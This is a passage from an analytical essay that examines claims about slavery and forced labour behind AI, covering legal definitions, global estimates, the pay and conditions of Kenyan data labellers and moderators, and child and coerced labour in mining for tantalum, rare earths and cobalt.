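- **The act:** recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person.
- **The means:** force or other coercion, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability, or paying someone who has control over the victim.
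- **The purpose:** exploitation, which includes at least sexual exploitation, forced labour, slavery or similar practices, servitude and the removal of organs.

For adults, the act, the means and the purpose must all be present. If a trafficker used any of the listed means, the victim's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant. For anyone under eighteen, prosecutors need only show the act and the purpose. A recruiter who brings a willing sixteen-year-old to a workplace to exploit her is a trafficker even if he told her the truth about the job.

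Trafficking doesn't require moving the victim, since harbouring someone is enough. The exploitation doesn't have to have begun either, as long as it is the purpose. A recruiter can therefore be guilty of trafficking before any forced labour has taken place, but an employer who forces people to work is not a trafficker unless the act and the means are also present.

The Protocol's weak point is that it gives examples of "exploitation" but doesn't define it. *The purpose of exploitation*, teaching material from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC), warns that this leaves room for interpretation and leads to inconsistent national laws. The same recruiter might therefore count as a trafficker in one country but not in another.

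### The global estimate

"Modern slavery" is not a category in any of these treaties. Walk Free's *Global findings* uses it as an umbrella term for several types of exploitation, including forced labour, trafficking and forced marriage. The best-known estimate, which Walk Free produced with the ILO and the UN's migration agency, is that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, with 27.6 million in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriage. Walk Free still gave this figure in November 2026, and no newer global estimate seems to have replaced it.

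Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* is based on surveys from 68 countries for forced labour and 75 for forced marriage, including interviews with 77,914 people, so its figures for the rest of the world had to be extrapolated. For forms of abuse that household surveys tend to miss, such as forced commercial sex, it also uses records of victims whom the migration agency and its partners had helped.

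Those methods can produce a reasonable order of magnitude, but "49.6 million" sounds more precise than it is. Surveyors cannot easily question someone locked in a workplace, and have trouble working in a country at war. Editorji's *50 million people lived in modern slavery last year* (2022) quotes Walk Free's founding director, Grace Forrest, calling the figure "undoubtedly conservative" because of gaps in the data on child marriage and the worst forms of child labour. She may well be right, though extrapolation can also lead to overestimates.

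The trend is even weaker evidence. The total was more than 23 per cent higher than in 2016, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million*, but forced labour contributed only 2.7 million of the increase. Forced labour hardly changed relative to world population, at roughly 3.5 people per thousand. Forced marriage accounts for about two-thirds of the rise, and some of that may reflect better data.

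The part of the estimate relevant to the labour behind AI is the 27.6 million people in forced labour. This figure does not count data work separately, so nobody can use it to work out how many data labellers are in forced labour.

### The dispute over the word

Kevin Bales, a sociologist who helped found the campaign group Free the Slaves, has done more than almost anyone to apply the word "slavery" to the present. Bales and Robbins (2001), in *No One Shall Be Held in Slavery or Servitude*, remark that most historians of slavery "do not know how lucky they are", since they study a trade that was legal. Researchers of present-day slavery study something that its perpetrators hide. Bales and other campaigners believe that the word moves the public and governments to act against an abuse that many people think ended in the nineteenth century. They can point to some success in Britain's Modern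 Slavery Act of 2015 and Australia's of 2018, which both require large companies to report on their supply chains.

Critics reply that the word "slavery" has been stretched too far. This began well before the present campaigns. In 1966 some members of the UN's Economic and Social Council tried and failed to have apartheid and colonialism classed as slavery or similar practices. But a UN working group later considered female genital mutilation, honour killings and street children under "contemporary forms of slavery". Allain (2007) argued that the term had lost legal value as it broadened, and complained that even Bales had discarded the legal definition for one of his own. Bales defines slaves as people who have lost their free will to someone who takes their labour and uses or threatens violence against them.

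That definition is wider than the law's in some ways but may be narrower in others. The Australian judgments describe no violence against the women in Tang's brothel, so Bales's test might have excluded some people whom the High Court recognised as slaves. Bales later joined Allain and other scholars in endorsing the Bellagio-Harvard Guidelines, which start from the 1926 text. The two sides are now much closer on what slavery means in law.

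Janie Chuang, an American law professor, warns of an "exploitation creep" in which officials and campaigners relabel forced labour as trafficking and trafficking as slavery. She believes this favours police and prosecutors, who pursue individual offenders, over labour inspectors and unions, who could change the conditions that make workers easy to exploit. Julia O'Connell Davidson, a British sociologist, goes further and would drop the term "modern slavery" altogether. She argues that singling out a few abuses as intolerable makes others look normal, including those that governments help to cause. For instance, a visa that ties a migrant to one employer may give that employer much of his power, yet the state that issued it can still appear to be the rescuer.

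Defenders of the term can answer that governments can both prosecute traffickers and inspect factories, and that a scandal about slavery may win votes for both. They can also argue that the label helps victims. On 17 November 2026, six days before Czerny's address, Freedom United's *Scammed migrant worker pushes UK to change modern slavery policy* reported that the Home Office would recognise financial exploitation of migrant workers as modern slavery, after a Pakistani care worker brought a legal challenge. People recognised as victims in Britain can get official support, so the wider definition could directly help people in her position. But Chuang could cite the same case to argue that migrants who have been cheated out of money should be able to get help without having to call it slavery.

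The critics' strongest case seems to be about statistics. In July 2026 the Morning Star's *Slavery is still a scourge of the modern world* described more than 50 million people as being in "enslavement" and contrasted them with over 20 million Africans captured in the transatlantic trade. Allain's figure for those taken from Africa is 12.5 million. The modern figure includes 22 million people in forced marriages and counts everyone affected on a single day, whereas the historical one adds up captures over some four centuries. Readers can therefore learn very little from the comparison about whether slavery has grown.

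The word "slavery" does less harm in a campaign slogan than in a factual claim about a particular workplace. Someone who says a company uses slave labour should be able to say which powers of ownership the company exercises over the workers. If the evidence shows forced labour or unpaid wages, those terms are more accurate and make it easier to identify the law that applies.

### Five questions to ask about a case

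The treaty definitions can be turned into a short test of five questions. All five are worth asking even after a "yes", because several crimes may overlap.

1. **Does anyone control the worker as an owner controls property?** Buying or selling the worker is the clearest sign, along with near-total control of movement and unrestricted use of the person's labour. If so, it may be slavery.
2. **Does anyone threaten a penalty for refusing to work or for leaving?** Violence counts, and so do threats to call the immigration police, keep documents or withhold wages already earned.
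3. **Is the worker really free to leave?** A right to resign on paper isn't enough if using it would bring the penalty. Work under threat that the worker did not freely accept, or can no longer leave, is forced labour.
4. **Did anyone recruit, move or house the worker through deception, coercion or abuse of vulnerability?** If the purpose was exploitation, this is trafficking.
5. **Is the worker under eighteen?** If so, recruitment for exploitation is trafficking even without deception or coercion, and child labour laws apply as well.

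A hypothetical 24-year-old worker labels photographs in an office for ten hours a day. She earns less than the legal minimum wage, and her manager shouts at her. She knew the pay when she accepted the job. If she resigns, she gets her last month's wages and nobody comes after her. The answer to the third question is yes, and the answer to the other four is no. Her employer is breaking the law on wages and perhaps on hours, but under the ILO's definition this is not forced labour, let alone slavery. India's Supreme Court would call it forced labour because of the wage. It would also be forced labour under the ILO's definition if the manager held back three months' pay and told her she would lose it by leaving, since that would be a penalty.

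Suppose a man of 30 goes abroad to work in an electronics factory. A recruiter working with the factory promised him $900 a month. On arrival he learns that he will earn $400 and owes $5,000 for his flight and recruitment fee. The manager locks up his passport until he has paid, and warns that the police will arrest him if he doesn't have it. He lives in a shared flat and can go out in the evenings.

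He works under threat of a penalty and cannot really leave, so this is forced labour. It is probably trafficking too, because the recruiter deceived him to place him in that position. It is also debt bondage under the 1956 definition if the manager takes too little off the debt for his work, or keeps adding charges so that it never ends. Slavery is harder to establish, since his evenings are his own and nobody has bought him. But if the manager sold the debt to another factory and sent him there with it, a court that followed *Tang* could well find that he was a slave.

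## Data labelling and content moderation

Most data workers whom researchers have interviewed applied for their jobs and can resign. They complain mainly about low pay, insecure contracts, constant monitoring and, in some jobs, months of looking at violent images. These conditions fall well short of the legal definition of slavery. But some practices come close to forced labour, especially when a migrant's right to stay in the country depends on keeping the job.

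### What data workers do

The simplest data work is labelling. A worker might draw a box around every pedestrian in a frame of video, and engineers then train a model on thousands of these frames until it can find pedestrians by itself. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, helped bring about modern computer vision. *Engineered precarities* (2026), by the research organisation Aapti Institute and Germany's development agency GIZ, reports that ImageNet's creators distributed the labelling through an online platform because this was faster and cheaper than recruiting college students.

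Chatbot developers rely on people to write and rate answers. A worker writes a question and a good answer to it, and the developer trains the model to imitate many such examples. The model then produces two answers to the same question, and a worker picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model.

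Other workers test chatbots for harmful output. They might try to get instructions for building a weapon, and they record which attempts worked so that the developer can fix the chatbot.

Content moderators mostly review social media posts. When a user or software flags a post, a moderator checks it against the company's rulebook and decides whether to remove it. These decisions can also help train software that screens later posts. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, point out the irony that workers look at toxic material to build systems that protect users from it.

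As chatbots improve, AI developers need fewer people to rate simple answers and more specialists, such as programmers and doctors, who can write hard problems and judge the solutions. Developers also use more synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by a model. Neither trend helps people whose experience is in simpler tasks. In *Life After Meta* (2026), WageIndicator, a foundation that collects data on pay, describes Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan with eight years in data labelling who cannot use his skills in any other field and does not know whether he will have a job in two months.

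Software could take over some of the worst moderation work. It can already recognise known images of child abuse and blur graphic pictures before a person sees them. But Du and Okolo warn that it works poorly on slang and mixed languages, such as Sheng, a Kenyan variety of Swahili. According to a leaked Facebook document they cite, algorithms wrongly treated nonviolent Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but companies will probably still want people to check the difficult cases.

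### How the work reaches them

AI and social media companies often buy this labour from outsourcing firms. One of the best known is Sama, which is based in San Francisco and in 2025 employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Its clients have included Meta, Microsoft, NASA and Walmart. Workers at such firms usually have fixed-term contracts and report to an office, where some process a continuous queue of tasks.

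Other workers find tasks on online platforms, usually as self-employed contractors. They pay for their own electricity and internet connection, and may have to pass unpaid qualifying tasks before they can earn anything. Joan Kinyua, a former labeller who is now president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that workers could sit at their laptops for hours without knowing when a task would arrive. The association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, had just seen a platform offering $0.30 for 1,000 tasks.

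Workers may not know whom they work for. According to Du and Okolo, one investigation found that Kenyans labelling data for the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI, a large American data company. This makes it hard to complain to the company that sets the budget and deadline.

Software does much of the supervising. Aapti Institute and GIZ list webcams that confirm a worker's identity, records of keystrokes and idle time, and scores for speed and accuracy that can trigger a warning or removal. Their evidence, from more than 35 expert interviews and three group consultations, shows that these practices exist but not how common they are. In paragraph 150 of the Vatican's English text of the encyclical, Leo XIV warns that AI can subject workers to "automated surveillance" and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. He is writing about workers who use AI, but the description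 also fits many of the people who help make it.

### Pay, contracts and fear of dismissal

The most detailed recent study of a single employer is Fairwork (2025), which covers Sama. Fairwork, an Oxford project that scores companies on their treatment of workers, interviewed 32 current or recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda, met managers and examined company policies. Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff, so they found interviewees through unions, other contacts and social media. Workers with grievances were probably more likely to come forward.

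Fairwork gave Sama three out of ten, down from five in 2023. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks enough evidence to award it, so a missing point does not prove a violation. Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays above the legal minimum wage and on time. In August 2025 the firm raised its lowest Kenyan salary by 2 per cent, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month. This is still below independent estimates of a living wage that account for a worker's dependants.

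Sama gives no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for years. Between contracts it leaves workers "benched", waiting without wages in the hope of another. Workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Some said managers pressed them to do unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal, and one man said managers controlled even toilet visits.

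WageIndicator, working with the Data Labelers Association, surveyed data workers across Kenya and published the first results in June 2026. After adjusting for hours, 94 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", an estimate of what self-employed workers need to cover their living and work costs. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main employer or platform, and men earned 26,107 (about $200). Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work that month.

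These figures come from only 57 anonymous volunteers, whom the association helped to recruit during a wave of layoffs. They are still useful because, as WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* notes, there is little data on what these workers earn. Sama's lowest salary is higher than both averages. Despite the criticism it has attracted, Sama may therefore pay better than much other data work in Kenya, although some respondents may have worked fewer hours.

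Reports of 20-hour working days need careful interpretation. McKeown, citing a 2024 television report, mentions 20-hour shifts at $1.50 to $2 an hour. Kanyugi also told WageIndicator of 20-hour days, but among people doing three jobs at once. His account is evidence of very low pay, but it does not show that any one employer demands such hours.

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the human rights organisation Equidem, is based on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. (Altiorem's summary for investors, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, gives 116 workers and leaves out Ghana.) Equidem reports that companies silence workers with non-disclosure agreements, punish them for speaking out and obstruct unions. Non-disclosure agreements make abuse harder to discover, though they do not force anyone to work. Du and Okolo report that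 moderators in Turkey alleged that an outsourcing firm serving TikTok fired them for trying to unionise.

### Psychological harm

Du and Okolo report that 76 of the workers in Equidem's research, from Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, described 60 separate incidents of psychological harm, including depression, panic attacks, post-traumatic stress disorder and dependence on drugs or alcohol. One person may have described several incidents, so the number of workers affected could be lower than 60. Interviews like these are good evidence that some moderators suffer serious harm, but they cannot show how common it is in the profession or how much of it the job caused.

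Individual accounts make it plausible that moderation work causes psychological harm. Du and Okolo cite a former moderator who said he read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day and lost his family because of the psychological toll. Some labellers see similar material because AI companies need labelled examples of it. AFP (2025), for example, reported on workers who label images of crime scenes.

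HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract* (April 2026) describes an investigation by two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa. The investigation reported that annotators at Sama had to view footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses that showed people in the bathroom and in intimate moments. The people filmed, as well as the workers, may be victims. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating possible privacy violations.

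The companies dispute much of this. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta told Equidem that it requires its contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock, while OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing topics, offers a support hotline and lets them stop a task at any time. The option to stop helps only if workers who use it don't lose pay or fall behind on their targets.

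Exhaustion is more widespread than trauma. Six in ten respondents to WageIndicator's survey said their work was mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future, though the layoffs at the time may explain part of this.

### The lawsuits in Kenya and Ghana

Much of the earlier reporting on Kenya concerned Sama's moderation of Facebook posts, which the firm stopped in March 2023. The legal disputes about that work continue.

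Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama over working conditions. In June 2022 Meta's lawyers argued that a Kenyan court could not try the company because it was not registered there. The judge disagreed in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit*.

A second group of 183 moderators sued in March 2023, after Meta decided to close its moderation hub at Sama. They allege that the layoffs were retaliation for complaints about working conditions, and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Conflict of Laws, a legal website, notes that the closure left many of the employees without work permits.

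Both groups of plaintiffs accuse the companies of human trafficking and unfair dismissal. A judge was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, as Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported. The Court of Appeal's decision was an important victory on who can be sued and where, but it did not establish that the allegations were true. In a separate suit, 30 former moderators are demanding 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not comply, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

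In Ghana, moderators who worked for Majorel are also suing Meta. Du and Okolo report that the moderators' complaints include cramped living quarters and exposure to images of murder and abuse. If an employer controls the housing, workers who resign may lose their homes as well as their wages.

In April 2026 Meta ended its remaining contract with Sama, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. HapaKenya reported speculation that Meta was withdrawing because of the smart glasses affair. Seven months later the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators'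 welfare because it never formally employed them.

### Checking Leo's description

In paragraph 173 Leo writes that "millions of people" do this work. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have a reliable count. Du and Okolo cite a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million "data laborers". But Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) gives almost the same upper figure, 435 million, for everyone who earns income through labour platforms, so the number of data workers must be far smaller.

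Leo adds that many of the workers are young. WageIndicator's respondents in Kenya were about 27 years old on average, which supports his claim. Most also had a bachelor's degree, which he does not mention.

Leo's claim that the workers are "predominantly women" is weaker. WageIndicator's survey included similar numbers of men and women, but it covered only 57 people in one country, so it can't establish the proportion worldwide. Leo may be right about particular workplaces or countries, and his phrase "in many cases" allows for exceptions.

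"Minimal wages" is fair if it means pay close to the legal minimum and too low for a decent life, but it would be wrong to infer, at least in Kenya, that most of these workers earn less than the law requires. Leo also says that the work often involves disturbing material. This is true of moderation, but Sama's clients include retailers, farming businesses and makers of self-driving vehicles, and some labelling work, such as labelling tomatoes, is not traumatic.

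### Is any of it forced labour?

The five legal questions from the previous section separate bad jobs from coerced ones. The first is whether anyone controls the worker as an owner controls property. Nothing in the Fairwork or WageIndicator studies suggests this, so they give no grounds for calling the work slavery in law.

Threats of a penalty are harder to judge. Sama workers told Fairwork they were pressured to do unpaid overtime or lose their jobs. The risk of dismissal cannot be enough to make a job forced labour, because nearly all employees face it if they refuse to work. But these workers were refusing, or wanted to refuse, extra work that was unpaid. Some workers in Equidem's research also reported forced unpaid overtime and withheld payments. The withheld payments matter more if they kept anyone from leaving.

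Most workers seem free to leave. One told Fairwork that when staff asked for higher pay or shorter hours, managers replied, "You have a choice; you can quit." The reply is callous, but managers using forced labour would be unlikely to give it.

Migrant moderators may be less free. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* cites a report that migrant moderators who were dismissed would have to leave Kenya and so lose access to justice. A manager's threat to dismiss them could therefore also be a threat to remove them from the country. If a manager used that threat to make a migrant do work they had not agreed to, the case for calling it forced labour would be strong. The published accounts of the lawsuit show that migrants were vulnerable in this way, but not that managers exploited that vulnerability.

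The moderators' trafficking claims depend on the fourth question, which is about recruitment. The fifth is about children, who are a prominent concern in mining but not in data work.

Michael, a Sama worker whose name Fairwork changed, said his pay did not cover his needs, so he had to borrow and was often trapped in a cycle of debt. Fairwork does not say that he owed the money to Sama or had pledged his work as security, so his debts are a sign of poverty rather than debt bondage.

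Hiruy Gebreegziabher, a researcher on modern slavery, told McKeown that many data workers face deceptive recruitment and harsh conditions, but that their work is technically consensual and not necessarily bad enough to count as slavery in the strict sense. He also studied a clear case of modern slavery, in which traffickers took African tech workers to Asia and forced them to do digital work for people the workers couldn't identify. Such cases justify Leo's alarm, but they are limited evidence of conditions in an ordinary labelling office in Nairobi.

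Campaigners such as Walk Free speak more cautiously of "risks" of forced labour. Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), which draws on more than 200 interviews with data workers and food delivery riders, finds such risks widespread among people hired through outsourcing and logistics firms. Anti-Slavery International's *Platform economy* acknowledges that involuntariness and coercion are hard to determine in platform work. An app that cuts off someone's income without explanation has a great deal of power over them, even if they can log out at any time.

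### The case for these jobs

Defenders of the industry can point out that people want this work. So many Kenyans have entered the market that tasks have become hard to find. President Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services, and Scale AI says its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. Kinyua remembers that her pay was low, "but at least I was earning something".

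Meta's departure from Sama supports this argument, because the 1,108 people who lost bad jobs did not move into better ones. According to the Data Labelers Association, many planned to try other platforms or leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves. The association wants new employers to come to Kenya.

But a job can be better than unemployment and still treat people badly. The long queue of applicants also weakens the bargaining position of current workers. In Fairwork's report, a Sama annotator called Faith said that when workers raise problems, managers remind them how many others would take the job. And to show that data work pays above local alternatives, one would need to compare it with what the same graduates could earn in a bank or a school, not just with the minimum wage. The better conclusion is that these workers need stronger rights and more employers competing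 for them, since a boycott could leave them with neither.

The labelling business can survive higher standards. Du and Okolo mention Karya, a labelling platform that promises fair wages to people in rural India. Paid waiting time and longer contracts would also cost little compared with what AI companies spend on computing.

### What workers have won

Kenyan data workers have formed the Data Labelers Association, which gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 by June 2026. Moderators have formed an African union and a global alliance of unions.

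Some employers have changed their practices. CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm, now offers contracts of three and six months on new projects. Sama stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software in 2023, and during Fairwork's latest assessment it made or promised 22 further changes. It now counts compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time, and its illness policy covers mental health conditions caused by the work. It has adopted a policy on freedom of association but not recognised any independent union. Sama's new promises deserve some scepticism, because Fairwork could not confirm that it had carried out seven of the 24 it made in 2023.

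The biggest legal advance came on 12 June 2026, when the International Labour Organization's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first treaty devoted to work through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, voted against, and Britain abstained. Human Rights Watch says the treaty applies to online work such as data labelling and content moderation.

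De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in negotiating the ILO's convention on platform work, explains its main protections in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. Governments must eliminate forced labour and protect the right to organise for all platform workers, including the self-employed. They must decide who is an employee mainly by how the work is done and paid, regardless of the contract's wording. Workers can ask for a written explanation and human review of serious automated decisions, such as the closure of an account.

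The treaty also gives workers the right to withdraw from a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in "imminent and serious danger". De Stefano thinks this right should protect online workers from harmful content. It may help someone in acute distress, but a moderator whose health declines over months could struggle to show the danger was imminent.

Pay was more contested. Under the treaty, employees must receive at least the applicable minimum wage, but governments need only consider whether a minimum should apply to the self-employed. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* counts the treaty's definitions and scope as a win for workers, but says labour groups had to weaken or drop other demands.

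It is also unclear how far the treaty helps people in outsourcing offices. The treaty defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. Freelance labelling on Remotasks easily fits this definition. A Sama employee who labels images for a single large client may not be covered unless Sama or the client counts as a platform. The treaty covers intermediaries, but only those that supply workers to a platform.

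The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and none appears to have done so yet. The conference also ran out of time to finish a Recommendation with more detailed guidance. But in late 2025, according to Fairwork, Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for violations of labour and human rights, and 35 workers had challenged it in court.

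## Mining for AI hardware and checks on supply chains

The evidence of child labour and coercion is much stronger for mining than for data work. Within mining, it is good for tantalum, tin and cobalt, and weak for the rare earths that Leo XIV mentions in the encyclical. The connection with AI also varies by metal, because some are on every server's circuit boards and others go mainly into car and phone batteries.

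### From a Congolese hillside to a server

The best-documented case is tantalum, which comes from an ore called coltan. Manufacturers use it mostly in capacitors, which store charge and help keep the voltage on a circuit board steady. Congo and Rwanda produced about 60 per cent of the world's tantalum in 2024, according to US government figures that Swissinfo cites.

Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a year-long investigation by a campaign group, traces coltan, a tantalum ore, from the mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo, which supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. M23, a rebel group that Rwanda's army supports, captured these mines in April 2024. One worker told the investigators that M23 beats and fines people who defy its orders. Coltan traders pay $4 a kilo to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government, and have to show a receipt at M23's roadblocks.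 UN experts estimated that M23 was making $800,000 a month.

The traders then take the ore over the border to Kigali, Rwanda's capital. UN experts estimate that they moved more than 120 tonnes a month between May and October 2024. Rwandan exporters mix the Congolese ore with local ore, which makes its origin "virtually impossible to trace", according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*.

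Rwandan law requires exporters to trace their minerals. Most have relied on ITSCI, a scheme in which officials attach numbered tags to bags of ore that supposedly have no link to conflict. Four traders told Global Witness that smuggled coltan from Rubaya gets these tags too. One said he phones the Rwandan mining authorities, who bring him as many as he needs. Another said the exporter puts on the tags "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan".

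Exporters sell the ore through middlemen to smelters, most of them in China. The smelters usually mix ore from several countries before extracting the tantalum with heat and acid, after which nobody can tell where the metal came from by examining it. By then, a false tag in Rwanda has already removed the ore's origin from the paperwork. The false tag is the more serious failure, because a smelter with accurate records could still name the mines that supplied it.

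Global Witness concludes that Ningxia Orient, a state-owned Chinese smelter, bought conflict coltan from the Rwandan exporter Sunrise Metal Company. It also found shipments from Ningxia Orient to Samsung subsidiaries in the Philippines, where Samsung makes capacitors. Ningxia Orient denies buying any material connected to the conflict. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all report smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness links to Rubaya, and none replied to its questions. This is good evidence that conflict tantalum enters the supply chain for servers, though nobody can show that a particular server contains it.

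Many of the witnesses are anonymous smugglers, but the trade figures support their accounts. Rwanda's official coltan exports grew more than two and a half times between 2021 and 2025. UN experts say Rwanda inflated its production figures to disguise smuggled ore, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*. A Rwandan spokeswoman replied that her country regulates its mining sector and has invested in mineral processing. That could explain some of the growth, but outsiders can't check because Rwanda does not publish production figures for individual mines.

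German scientists developed a chemical "fingerprint" test to check where tantalum, tin and tungsten ores come from, but Rwanda has refused to use it because it doubts the test's reliability. An ordinary laboratory report can also give clues to an ore's origin. Global Witness saw one for a sample that contained over 41 per cent tantalum, much more than typical Rwandan ore.

### Do children crush rare earths?

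Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, including those in hard drives. *Magnifica Humanitas* describes children and adolescents crushing the material, but workers in Myanmar, one of the largest suppliers of the heavier rare earths, do not crush it.

*Rare earth mining in Kachin State, Myanmar* (Meehan and Dan, 2024) draws on more than 120 interviews to describe the mining method. Workers drive pipes into a hillside and drip in an ammonium solution for weeks or months. The solution dissolves the rare earths in the clay and drains into tanks at the bottom of the hill. Workers add chemicals to make the metals settle as a sludge, dig it out, and burn it in furnaces for two or three days.

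The work is still dangerous. The solution loosens the soil, and companies do not assess the risk of landslides. A landslide in June 2024 killed more than twenty people, and a second, two weeks later, left more than fifty missing. Furnace workers reported nosebleeds and headaches but did not know the cause.

Most of the workers are between 15 and 50, so some are legally children. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that families also blame chemical exposure for the deaths of mine workers, "including children". Leo is therefore right that adolescents do dangerous work to produce rare earths, but he seems to be wrong about the kind of work they do.

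He could be right about somewhere else. Large companies that mine rare earths from hard rock crush it with machines, but some rare earths come from monazite, a by-product of tin mining, and children may break up ore that contains it. Evidence of this is hard to find. The U.S. Department of Labor's *2024 List of Goods Produced by Child Labor or Forced Labor* does not include rare earths from any country. That does not rule out child labour, since armed groups control the mining areas in Myanmar and researchers struggle to get in.

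Leo most likely used "rare earths" loosely for the minerals in electronics, as many people do. His sentence would have been accurate if he had written "cobalt", since Amnesty International has documented children crushing cobalt ore in Congo. The theologian Léocadie Lushombo, who helped present the encyclical, is Congolese, and McKeown connects the passage on slavery with children Lushombo saw in her home country.

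### Other minerals, and how much AI uses

The U.S. Department of Labor's *List of Goods Produced by Child Labor or Forced Labor* (2024) is the most convenient source for comparing countries. The department lists a good from a country if it has "reason to believe" that producers there use child or forced labor. An entry does not show how many workers are affected or which mines are free of these practices.

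| Mineral | Findings by the U.S. Department of Labor | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | Congo: child labour, forced labour and forced child labour | Capacitors, including those in servers |
| Tin | Congo: child labour, forced labour and forced child labour. Bolivia and Indonesia: child labour | Solder that joins components to circuit boards |
| Cobalt | Congo: child labour and forced labour | Batteries, with small amounts in chips |
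| Mica | India and Madagascar: child labour | Electrical insulation, paint and cosmetics |
| Silicon | China: forced labour | Chips, solar panels and alloys |
| Rare earths | None | Magnets in motors, hard drives and fans |

Estimates of how many children work in mining are old and rough. In 2014 UNICEF estimated that about 40,000 children worked in mines across southern Congo, but this covered other minerals as well as cobalt. The charity Terre des Hommes has estimated that more than 10,000 children work in mica mining in Madagascar and about 22,000 in India. Informal mines have no payroll, so researchers extrapolate from visits and interviews.

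Congo mines over 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, and small informal mines produce 15 to 30 per cent of that, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Critical Minerals Stockpiling by Governments Risks Fueling Forced and Child Labor*. By those figures, informal Congolese mines supply roughly a tenth to a fifth of the world's cobalt. Only some of the miners are children, so most cobalt does not come from children working with hand tools.

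Cobalt is also a poor example of a mineral that AI depends on. Batteries account for most cobalt demand, and many of the backup batteries in data centres contain none. Leo writes of "devices and microprocessors", and cobalt is used mainly in the devices. Tantalum and tin are much more closely connected to servers.

Even so, AI accounts for a small share of demand for most of these minerals. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres would account for about 2 per cent of demand for copper and silicon by 2030, and a little over 3 per cent for rare earths. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, though AI construction may have exceeded the forecast. There seems to be no reliable estimate for tantalum, which phones, laptops, cars and aircraft also need. If AI companies stopped buying, mining at Rubaya would almost certainly continue. The companies are still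 responsible for what they buy, but it would be misleading to say that AI created these abuses.

### Child labour, forced labour or slavery?

International law forbids hazardous work for anyone under 18, even if the child wants the job and the parents agree. A boy of 14 who breaks cobalt ore alongside his family is therefore doing hazardous child labour. It becomes forced labour if someone makes him do it under threat. The American list has separate columns for child labour and forced labour, and mica from Madagascar appears only under child labour.

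Global Witness collected evidence of children at the Rubaya mines and reported beatings and fines by M23. Because the mines are so dangerous, the children's presence is enough to establish child labour. The violence suggests forced labour if M23 uses it to make people dig or to keep them from leaving. A digger who comes for the money and pays an illegal tax is a victim of extortion rather than forced labour.

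Many miners in Myanmar told Meehan and Dan that some companies kept workers' identity cards to stop them from leaving, even when the pay was lower than agreed. The case for calling this forced labour is strong for those workers. But many others pay brokers $95 to $143 to get a job at the mines, stay a few months and return the next year. Men who lay pipes often borrow about $72 from the site manager for equipment, and he deducts it from their pay. Some of them can earn up to $43 a day before expenses, so this loan alone is not debt bondage.

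The forced labour behind Chinese silicon and aluminium is of another kind. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the state transfers Uyghurs and other minorities from the Xinjiang region to factories under constant surveillance and threats of detention. China denies this. (The connection with AI is weaker for silicon than it looks, because chipmakers need an exceptionally pure grade that comes largely from Germany, Japan and the United States.)

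None of this evidence shows that anyone exercises the powers of an owner over the miners. Slavery in the legal sense may exist at some of these sites, but the workers' ages and the danger of the work are not enough to establish it.

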